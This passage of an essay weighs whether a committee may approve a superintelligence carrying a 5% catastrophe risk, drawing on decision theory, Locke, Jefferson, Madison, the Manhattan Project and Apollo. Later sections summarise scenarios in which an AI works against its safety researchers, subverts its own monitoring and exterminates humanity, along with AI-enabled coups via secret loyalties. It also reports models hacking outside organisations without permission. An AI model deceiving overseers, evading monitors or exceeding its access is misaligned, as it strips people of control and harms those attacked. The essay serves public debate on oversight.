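7*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 6*q*.

This exceeds 2 whenever *q* is greater than one in six. A year of research with a 20% chance of settling the question would be worthwhile, but a year in which everyone stopped work would not.

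However, the argument does not support a ban at every level of risk. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value*, irreversibility is a drawback of acting that people still have to weigh against the benefits. If the chance of disaster in the example were only 1%, building now would be worth 9.6 and waiting to learn would be worth 8.9, so the developers should build. But if the disaster were worth −1,000 instead of −30, waiting would again be better, even at 1%. Jonas's rule amounts to treating the loss as too great for any benefit to balance.

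Waiting is also less useful if people can learn only by building, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann contrast oil, which companies may have to find by drilling exploratory wells, with the medicinal value of wild plants, which biologists can study without clearing the forest. AI has something in common with both, because researchers can learn a good deal from weaker systems but may need the dangerous system itself for the most informative tests.

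This is a difficulty for the 2025 statement, which would forbid development as well as release. Its supporters can answer that an exploratory well is a small version of an oil field, so a failed well does not destroy the coast, whereas a superintelligence in a laboratory would already be the full-scale system. If it could escape or deceive its testers, building it to find out whether it was safe would already mean taking the risk that the tests were meant to assess.

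### The people who would die during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such arguments overlook the harm of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease, and that a superintelligence might cure both. He compares humanity to a heart patient, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

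His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Without it, people have on average about 40 more years to live. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

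(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

"Never" is a very unattractive alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In the first of these models, one person in forty dies each year before the launch, and the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With the committee's 5% risk, that is the best choice unless research is reducing the risk by more than about 37% a year. If the risk were halving every year, the ten should wait for about seven months, or about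 two and a half years if the risk started at 20%.

These results overstate the harm of a short delay. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, or about six and a half years of ordinary deaths. So even someone who counted only people now alive, and assumed that the system would end all ordinary deaths on its first day, should accept a delay of several years if the delay removed the risk.

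Bostrom's longer models often favour a pause too. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can test it, so he recommends moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

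*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of existing people, so it leaves out the people who would never be born after an extinction. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that this was the correct stance, but that it might form part of a more plausible one. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which did count these people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

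Another problem with the surgical comparison is that a heart patient risks only her own life. Humanity is also not dying in the way that its members are, since children replace their parents. Jonas would therefore class the end of ageing as a supreme good rather than as the prevention of a supreme evil. A person of 85 might reasonably ask why her death does not count as a supreme evil.

Supporters of a ban should admit that it could lead to many deaths, which nobody could reverse. But a deadly delay, like a wrongful execution, would still leave a forum to judge the decision. The survivors could vote out the politicians who had prolonged the ban, then lift it.

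### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle is incoherent because every choice carries some risk. A ban on the insecticide DDT protects birds but may let malaria spread. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its safety is certain will let some patients die whom the drug could have saved. If the principle forbids any action that might do serious harm, it forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein thought people miss this contradiction because they notice only the risks they already fear.

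The committee's choice seems to fit this description. If the ten approve the system, they might lose control of it, and if they refuse, people it could have saved may die. The OECD makes a similar point about climate change, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and waiting leads to warming that nobody can reverse.

The rule discussed here avoids most of this problem because it is narrower. It forbids only actions that could destroy every forum, and a delay in curing cancer could not do that. Sunstein himself accepted that special precautions against catastrophe could make sense, provided that people also considered the downsides of those precautions.

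But some ways of refusing could also destroy every forum. While the ban is in force, everyone could die in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that a superintelligence might have prevented. Supporters could exclude far-fetched dangers by limiting the rule to dangers that a decision-maker can trace through a plausible series of steps. The committee's 5% risk easily passes that test, but a serious risk of nuclear war during a long ban might pass it too. If so, the ten would again have to compare two risks.

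### Who would enforce a ban

If governments did agree on a worldwide prohibition, they would have to find and stop anyone who broke it, and an agency powerful enough to do this everywhere might itself become impossible to remove. The prohibition would then have created the situation it was meant to prevent. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with secret programmes and national security exemptions that move AI into the military, where there is less democratic oversight.

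He also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to someone who resolves to swim, finds the water cold, and puts it off every time. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait, they may never find the right day to lift the ban.

The natural reply is to apply the rule to the ban too, so that nobody may set up an enforcement agency that others could not abolish. Governments could make the ban expire every few years unless their parliaments renewed it. They could let inspectors check large data centres but leave any punishment to the member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, works roughly like this, and there is little fear that it will seize power. But a weak agency can fail at its task. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear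 bomb four years later.

The choice between a weak agency and a dangerous one would become harder with time. Training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. If chips and software kept improving during the ban, smaller sites would be enough, and Bostrom mentions the extreme case of a superintelligence that could run on consumer hardware. In that case, inspectors would have to watch ordinary homes and offices. A five-year ban is therefore much easier to reconcile with democratic control than a fifty-year one.

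There might also be no agreement to enforce. If only careful developers obeyed the rule, they would leave the decision to careless ones. A supporter can reply that the prohibition applies to everybody, and that the danger from rivals is a reason to negotiate. Bostrom, who opposes a long ban, thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend their largest training runs temporarily, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres were idle. Without such an agreement, the strict rule still requires the ten to refuse, even if they expect a more reckless rival to go ahead and their refusal makes a disaster more likely.

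## The view that necessity or shared danger justifies acting anyway

Many people would reject a rule that made a disaster more likely. If the ten had good reason to think that someone more reckless would act in their place, they might feel obliged to approve the AI system and leave others to argue about whether they had the right. They could say that leaders have always broken rules when survival depended on it, and that nobody needs to threaten them with punishment because they would suffer any disaster along with everyone else.

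### Breaking the law to save the country

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke defended the prerogative of rulers, which he defined as a power to act "for the public good, without the prescription of the law", and sometimes even against it. He argued that rulers need this power because parliaments are not always in session, act slowly and cannot foresee everything. To stop a fire spreading along a street, for example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house, whatever the law says about property.

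Locke expected results to settle most disputes over prerogative, because people rarely question a power that has plainly helped them. He also saw that this tolerance was risky, since bad rulers treated the liberties of good ones as precedents. If a ruler set out to enslave or destroy the people, they would have "no judge on earth" and could only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant armed resistance. He thought nobody could give up the right to resist, because a person has no right to destroy himself and so cannot give anyone else the right to destroy him.

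Locke's last safeguard was armed resistance, which would be useless against an AI system that nobody could stop, so the ten's decision could remove it. A supporter of the ten might reply that Locke allowed governments to risk lives, since he let officers order soldiers to march up to the mouth of a cannon. But the officer endangers some people to preserve the rest, like the man who pulls down one house to save a street, whereas the ten would risk everyone for a chance at a better life.

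In *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, a letter of September 1810, the former president wrote that obeying the law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, because a country that perishes through "scrupulous adherence to written law" loses the law as well. He thought George Washington was right to fire cannon at a citizen's house during the battle of Germantown and to level the suburbs of Yorktown.

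Jefferson stated a condition that Locke had left vague. An officer who breaks the law acts "at his own peril" and must "throw himself on the justice of his country". His judges must put themselves in his position and consider only what he knew at the time. Jefferson also limited permission to break the law to great matters where there was no time to act legally.

The letter was about General James Wilkinson, who had arrested supposed members of Aaron Burr's conspiracy in New Orleans and sent them to the capital without the local trial that the law required. Wilkinson expected a British fleet that did not exist. Congress held inquiries into his conduct, and a court martial acquitted him in 1811. Historians later established from Spanish records that he had been a paid agent of Spain for years, and he had been close to Burr before turning on him. He had therefore helped to create the emergency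 he declared, and his judges did not know the whole story, though later generations could revise their verdict.

### Approval after the event

The legal scholar Oren Gross turned this tradition into a general model in 2003. On his account, officials who believe the nation is in grave danger may act outside the law, provided they openly admit what they are doing. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. It may forgive the officials or make them answer for the act and pay reparations.

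Gross would rather officials break the law and then face the public's verdict than stretch the law until it permits whatever a crisis seems to need, because a broken rule stays in force. He also thinks officials will hesitate if they can't be sure the public will approve. Abraham Lincoln took this kind of risk in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority while Congress was away. He explained himself to a special session in July, and Congress approved his military measures in August.

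The ten would have much less reason to hesitate. If their gamble failed, there would be no public left to refuse ratification. If it succeeded, they would be asking forgiveness from people who were alive, healthier and probably richer because of it. Gross's model needs a public that could plausibly refuse, but here the public could refuse only if the gamble had succeeded, when it would have no strong reason to.

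The obvious remedy is to seek approval first. Jefferson imagined that in 1805 the president could have bought the Floridas at a good price, but that Congress had not set aside the money and would not meet for three weeks. He thought the president should wait, because Congress could then approve the purchase legally, and should act alone only if he foresaw that opponents would delay the matter until the chance was gone.

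By that test, the ten could hardly ever claim necessity. Companies plan their largest training runs months or years ahead, so a parliament has plenty of time to meet. A sudden crisis, such as a rival's system escaping control, might require a decision overnight. But people can foresee this type of crisis, even if not its date, so a parliament could decide in advance who may do what.

International law sets a stricter test than Jefferson did. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state can plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It cannot do so if it contributed to the emergency, or if its act seriously impairs an essential interest of the international community as a whole. These rules apply to states, not companies or committees, but they show how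 narrow lawyers think the excuse should be. The ten would struggle to meet any of these conditions, including the last, because if the international community has any essential interests, keeping control of the future must be one of them.

### Review before and after a preventive war

Governments that fear a future attack face a similar choice between acting too soon and acting too late. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, note that Britain and France had better evidence against Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that averting the threat would have been easier in 1936. They reject both banning preventive war completely and letting any state that feels threatened start one at its own discretion.

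Under their proposal, a state that wants to attack must first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to accept an impartial review. After the war, the reviewers examine whether the state's statements were accurate and its use of force proportionate, and it faces sanctions if they were not. States that opposed the attack can also face sanctions if the review finds against them. If the Council blocks the attack, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own procedures.

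A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that before it acts, it should place assets in escrow with a third party, as the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis required. They were writing about nine months after the United States invaded Iraq to destroy weapons that nobody had found. A review could establish that error because the invasion left many people and institutions able to investigate it.

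The first stage would suit the ten well, because they would have to show their evidence to people outside their own companies and governments who could turn them down. The second stage could do harm. Suppose an international council has to approve the system, and its members are answerable afterwards for their votes. A member who votes yes faces no sanction for a catastrophe, because no reviewers would be left to impose it. A member who votes no may be sanctioned if another developer later builds the same system safely and reviewers decide that the refusal led to deaths. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the system would turn out to be safe 95 times in 100. A penalty that seems to treat both votes equally would therefore encourage members to approve the system.

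Buchanan and Keohane's scheme offers a partial answer, because reviewers also judge the accuracy of what each side said beforehand. They could punish members who hid evidence or misreported a forecast, but not those who honestly refused. That would make statements at the hearing more truthful, but the decision would still depend on the members' judgement at the time.

### Leaders who would share the disaster

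James Madison gave the best-known version of the argument from shared danger. In *Federalist 57*, published in February 1788, he answered critics who feared that the new House of Representatives would oppress ordinary people. He replied that any law its members made would apply fully to themselves and their friends. He called this one of the strongest bonds between rulers and people, and thought that without it every government would degenerate into tyranny.

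The ten could claim the same bond, but their interests would still differ from the public's if they had more to gain. Suppose the disaster would be a loss of 100 for each person. If the system works, a committee member gains 20, in wealth, fame or influence, and an ordinary citizen gains 2. With a 5% risk,

member: 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = +14

citizen: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 100 = −3.1.

The member should therefore approve and the citizen should refuse. Shared danger gives the member a reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one. Suppose further tests would lower the risk from 5% to 4%, but the delay would reduce everyone's benefits by a tenth. Testing would improve the citizen's expected result from −3.1 to about −2.3 but lower the member's from 14 to about 13.3, so the member will skip the tests even though they would reduce his own risk of dying.

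Madison's argument avoids this problem because a law that applies fully to legislators gives them the same benefits and burdens as everyone else. If the member's gain were also 2, he would want exactly what the citizen wants. Even capping his gain at about 5 would make him refuse at 5%. People who rely on shared danger should therefore also want to limit what the leaders of AI companies can gain, but few of them propose this. Madison listed the bond only as the fifth safeguard on the House. Another was that its members would soon have to face the voters again.

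History gives little reason to think that fear for their own lives makes leaders cautious enough. John F. Kennedy told his aide Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis had been between one in three and even. He and his family would have been in as much danger as most Americans. He took considerable care and was trying to prevent what he saw as a greater danger, but he still accepted a far larger risk than the ten's 5%.

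The risk also grows when several people can act separately. Suppose five companies are each considering a system that is too dangerous to build. All five leaders want to live, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The most optimistic leader decides for everyone, and wanting to live does not stop someone who believes the system is safe.

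### The calculations on igniting the atmosphere

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. The comparison is close because the physicists who built the atomic bomb had to consider whether it might kill everyone.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's theorists, raised the possibility that a fission bomb would be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the fusion released more energy than the hot air lost, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Another worry was that hydrogen in the oceans might fuse. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the theoretical work, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

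Many years later, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck about his reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". This is stricter than Hans Jonas's exception for a statesman whose country faces enslavement, and it agrees with Jonas's rule that nobody may stake humanity as a whole. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men pressed on because they feared that German scientists were working on their own bomb.

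Doing calculations and building a bomb could not ignite anything, so there is no contradiction here. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had come out above about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. The physicists argued on the basis of energy, rather than odds, that the reaction could not sustain itself.

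Three of the project's scientists set out that argument in a 1946 report, LA-602, a year after the first bomb test. They concluded that no self-propagating reaction was likely at any temperature, because radiation would always carry away more energy than fusion supplied. They found it disquieting that this safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could cause trouble. They recommended more work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory.

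They were right about the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The fallout made hundreds of people ill, including the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Able scientists can make serious mistakes of this kind, and outside reviewers are useful for finding them.

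Hardly anyone outside the project could have reviewed the ignition question in time. Most members of Congress did not know the project existed, and Harry Truman learned what it was only when he became president in April 1945. Congress passed control of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission in 1946 and created a committee to oversee it. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1954, but the hearing concerned his political associations and his views on the hydrogen bomb. No forum seems to have asked the physicists to justify the risk of ignition. They explained it to one another, and most other people heard about it years later as an anecdote.

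### Quarantine for the Moon

By the time of the Apollo programme, the public and several government agencies knew about the possible danger. Scientists in the 1960s could not rule out microbes on the Moon, and a few worried that astronauts might bring back an organism to which life on Earth had no resistance. NASA worked with a committee of officials from health, farming and wildlife agencies, so people outside the space programme examined its plans before the launch. NASA also built a sealed laboratory in Houston and agreed to isolate the astronauts for 21 days.

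The weak point was the landing. Lifting the capsule out of the Pacific with the crew still sealed inside would have been safest for everyone else, but NASA thought this too dangerous for the astronauts. Instead, a swimmer opened the hatch at sea and passed in isolation suits. Anything floating in the cabin could escape when the hatch opened, and Michael Collins, who flew on Apollo 11, later made fun of the arrangement for this reason.

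The historian Dagomar Degroot argued in 2023 that NASA officials knew the lunar quarantine would probably fail if dangerous microbes existed, but assured the public it would work. Laboratory equipment leaked, and some staff had to join the quarantine after contact with lunar material. The precautions looked successful because there were no dangerous microbes to contain.

NASA's officials lived on Earth too, so they shared the danger. But they also had a presidential deadline to reach the Moon by the end of the decade, and everyone would see on television if the astronauts died. They gave more weight to a definite risk to three men than to a remote risk to billions. Like the committee member who skips the extra tests, they accepted less safety for everyone because more safety would have put their own goals at risk.

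NASA found no sign of life in the samples and dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14. No official lost a job over the open hatch, and no inquiry examined whether the public had received an honest account. Without the outside committee, NASA might have taken fewer precautions, but the committee accepted the opening of the hatch, which made the other precautions much less effective. A constraint set in advance protects people only if someone is willing to delay a popular project to enforce it.

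### Better us than a rival

The committee cannot claim an emergency if refusal would simply leave things as they are. But if a less careful rival will build the system anyway, the committee can defend approval as a way of preventing a disaster, like pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading.

People in the AI industry have used this argument since before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, describes its work as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

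The argument is sound under certain conditions. Suppose a company's system would carry a 5% risk of permanent loss of control, its rival's would carry an 8% risk, and the two risks are independent.

| What the rival does | Total risk if the company builds | Total risk if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Builds only if the company refuses | 5% | 8% |
| Has a 50% chance of building if the company refuses, and otherwise never builds | 5% | 4% |
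| Builds whatever the company does | 12.6% | 8% |

The company reduces the risk only if the rival is very likely to act and the company's success would stop it. A company cannot normally stop another from building a similar system. It might do so by using its own system to take control of everyone else's, but then its leaders would hold the kind of unremovable power that accountability is supposed to prevent.

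The company's leader would want to build in all three cases. With the payoffs used earlier, he expects +14 from building in the first two and about +5 in the third, but a loss in every case if he refuses and becomes an ordinary citizen. He may be sincere when he says a rival leaves him no choice, but his claim is weak evidence that this is true.

His rivals can say the same about him. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. The argument has also tended to produce more competitors. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), calls the result "a race to the bottom of responsibility", in which each company excuses its own speed by pointing to someone who might be less careful.

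The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent because its rival was barely competing. The German army gave up on building a bomb in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany had already surrendered when they tested the first bomb in July 1945, so Compton's choice between Nazi slavery and the end of the world no longer existed. Competition with Germany had been a good reason to start the project, but nobody with the power to stop it reconsidered it when that reason disappeared.

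AI companies have better evidence about their rivals, who release competing products every few months. But it is doubtful that no one could persuade or force these rivals to stop too. Governments could find out, but the American government has favored speed. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, as saying "We need to win this SI race absolutely". It also reports that Donald Trump threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, shortly before their leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. A company facing such a threat has a better excuse for continuing than one that merely fears a competitor. But a government that makes restraint risky and then cites the race as a reason to hurry has contributed to the emergency, which the 2001 articles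 would count against it.

### Benefits that justify some harm

Altman has also defended accepting risk without pointing to a rival. In October 2026, he told a Politico podcast that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He said he would not accept a trade that eliminated every hack and scam, because people would do far more good than harm with the technology. He argued that if companies locked it away in the name of safety, most people would lose power over their own future.

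This is a reasonable view of ordinary harms. Societies accept car accidents and credit card fraud on the same grounds, and their courts and legislatures can tighten the rules if the harm grows. Altman told Tucker Carlson in a 2025 interview, "The person you should hold accountable is me" (Fortune, 2025). He was talking about the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour, where the offer makes sense because users, regulators and OpenAI's board would still be there to hold him accountable.

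He does not extend the argument to disasters. He told Politico that people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". By that standard, he would have to vote against the committee's 5%. His appeal to agency also supports voting against it, since a permanent loss of control would take away everyone's power over the future.

The disagreement is therefore about who decides that a risk is bounded. Austin objects that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice", and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. Altman's company had misjudged a risk only months earlier, when its models attacked Hugging Face, and they also hacked the Australian government. After those mistakes, the victims could complain and the company could change its procedures. A company that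 misjudged the risk of a more capable system might not get the chance to correct its mistake.

### Who gains from an emergency

O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks the talk of emergency is itself the problem. He argues that companies that warn of extinction make themselves seem indispensable and public debate seem like a luxury. He says this narrative "manufactures urgency to justify the erosion of democratic control". The sense of a deadline also helps companies raise money and draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

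Events have weakened part of O'Sullivan's case. He treats superintelligence largely as speculation and compares forecasts of it to decades of failed predictions, but the attacks of 2026 showed that AI systems could already break into other organisations' computers without permission. His charge of self-interest also fits some of the facts poorly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in September 2026, that Altman and other executives agreed, and that Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block or reverse releases. Someone who was using the danger only to escape oversight would not ask for such a regulator. O'Sullivan could fairly reply that it is easy to ask for these things while they all keep building AI.

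A person can profit from a real emergency. Fire brigades, for example, ask for more money after a bad fire. O'Sullivan's argument gives the public a reason to check claims of necessity, but it does not show that they are false.

The Roman republic had a sensible arrangement for emergencies. The senate could ask a consul to name a dictator, who took command for at most six months. By custom the consul named somebody else, so the man who declared the emergency did not receive the power. The Romans used this arrangement for about three centuries, until 202 BC. Sulla revived the office 120 years later, and he and then Julius Caesar held it without the old time limit. If the same arrangement applied to the committee, company executives could warn parliament about a reckless rival but could not certify the emergency themselves, and whoever certified it would gain nothing from the launch.

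## Which AI outcomes would leave no one able to hold anyone to account

A ruler with advanced AI, or an AI system that ruled for itself, could create lock-in, where nobody else can change the choices of one group or system. Rulers who escaped courts and elections have so far all been mortal, and they have depended on soldiers and officials who could turn on them. Julius Caesar, for example, became dictator for life early in 44 BC, and senators killed him on 15 March. A ruler with advanced AI might need far fewer soldiers and officials, and an AI system would not grow old.

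Other disasters would leave courts and voters about as powerful as they are now. The table sorts six feared outcomes by whether anyone could still judge and penalize the people who caused them, and whether anyone could still repair the harm. A "misaligned" AI system is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| Outcome | Forum | Sanction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | None | None |
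| Rule by a misaligned AI | Courts and parliaments may still meet, but cannot act against the AI | Only if the AI allows it | None |
| Seizure of power by a small group using AI | Courts and elections may continue, but cannot act against the group | None while the group keeps control | None while the group keeps control |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Survives in form, with less and less power | Possible, but hardly anyone is clearly at fault | Possible early on, then none |
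| Voluntary handover that nobody can revoke | People can still judge those who approved it | Only if the AI allows it | None |
| Severe but limited disaster | Survives | Possible, though a company may be unable to pay | Partial |

### A committee vote with two endings

The scenario *AI 2027* covers three of these outcomes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. They call it a forecast rather than a recommendation. They later added that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

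In the story, safety researchers at a company called OpenBrain find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome depends on two people's votes.

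If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that evidence never appears. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. By 2029, leaders are only pretending to lead, while everyone else lives on a generous basic income. In mid-2030, the ruling AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

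For about two and a half years, Congress and the courts still exist and could in theory put the six members on trial. But they could not shut the system down, because it has subverted its own monitoring and advises the officials who would have to act. They would also see no reason to try, since the economy is booming, most diseases have cures, and people laugh at those who predicted disaster. A jury would probably praise the six. After the extinction, the AI keeps something like a forum of its own, made up of bioengineered, human-like creatures who sit in offices and excitedly approve of everything it does.

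In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and eventually gets a superintelligence that obeys the committee. By then, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Only the full committee can approve changes to the AI's rules. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use the AI to plot in secret.

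At first, outsiders still have some power over the committee. It gives both parties equal help from the AI in the 2028 election, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might expose any cheating. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress is too slow, and wins easily. Voters could have removed the President, but not the executives. Once AI systems do most of the work of government, enforcing a law against the committee would require the committee's own AI. The members would then answer only to each other, much like the officials of Venice.

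### Taking power without an army

The slowdown ending concentrates power through a series of official decisions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a small group might seize power deliberately. Coups have usually needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the attempt collapsed within three days. Robot soldiers and AI officials would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to.

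Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could put a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everybody. A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and weapons design. Secret loyalties are the hardest to deal with because a court cannot try anyone for a coup it does not know about.

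Ordinary dictatorships often delay accountability without ending it. Argentina put its former military rulers on trial in 1985, two years after the return of democracy. People who seized power with AI could also lose it through a quarrel, a technical mistake or a foreign rival. Strong competitors would make lock-in less likely. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario the AI Futures Project published after its *AI 2027*, describes two rivals only a month behind the leading company, OpenBrain. But companies racing that closely also have less time to be careful.

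### Losing influence gradually

People could lose control without anyone seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want. Companies and governments that kept relying on humans would fall behind those that did not.

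*AI 2027* compares a country that gets almost all its revenue from AI companies to a poor state with giant oil fields. A government funded this way could still hold elections, but it would no longer depend on its citizens' work or taxes, so a general strike would put little pressure on it.

If officials handed a tenth of their remaining decisions to AI each year, after 20 years they would make only about 12% of the decisions they started with. No single year's change would look like giving up control, and each might save money or lives. Voters could sack the ministers responsible, but the new ministers would face the same pressure to keep up with other countries. By the time most people objected, there might be nobody left who knew how to do the work.

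*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within 5 to 20 years. A parliament that no longer understood these fields could still summon a minister but would not know what questions to ask.

The change may be slower than this suggests. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that people who had known five or ten years earlier what AI could do today would have expected far more unemployment. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) also reports that he conceded he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people. Employment is also an imperfect measure of human control, because an official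 who approves whatever the AI recommends still has a job.

### Giving power away on purpose

People might also choose to hand over control. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that if self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that if AI can prevent disasters better than any government, refusing its rule seems irrational or even unethical. Mills also mentions an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

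The article quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had told the *New York Times* in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

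Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He argued that the case against autocratic rule applied equally to rule by AI (Open Magazine, *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*). But he said that giving AI more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug could save many lives. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

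Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are compatible with the post if he was thinking of surgery or air traffic control, but harder to reconcile with it if "safety-critical" includes defence. The companies' public disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest, since Castro reports that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a version of the Harvard lecture, criticises an assumption held across the whole industry. Ball told his audience that people accept a future run by AI because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they like it.

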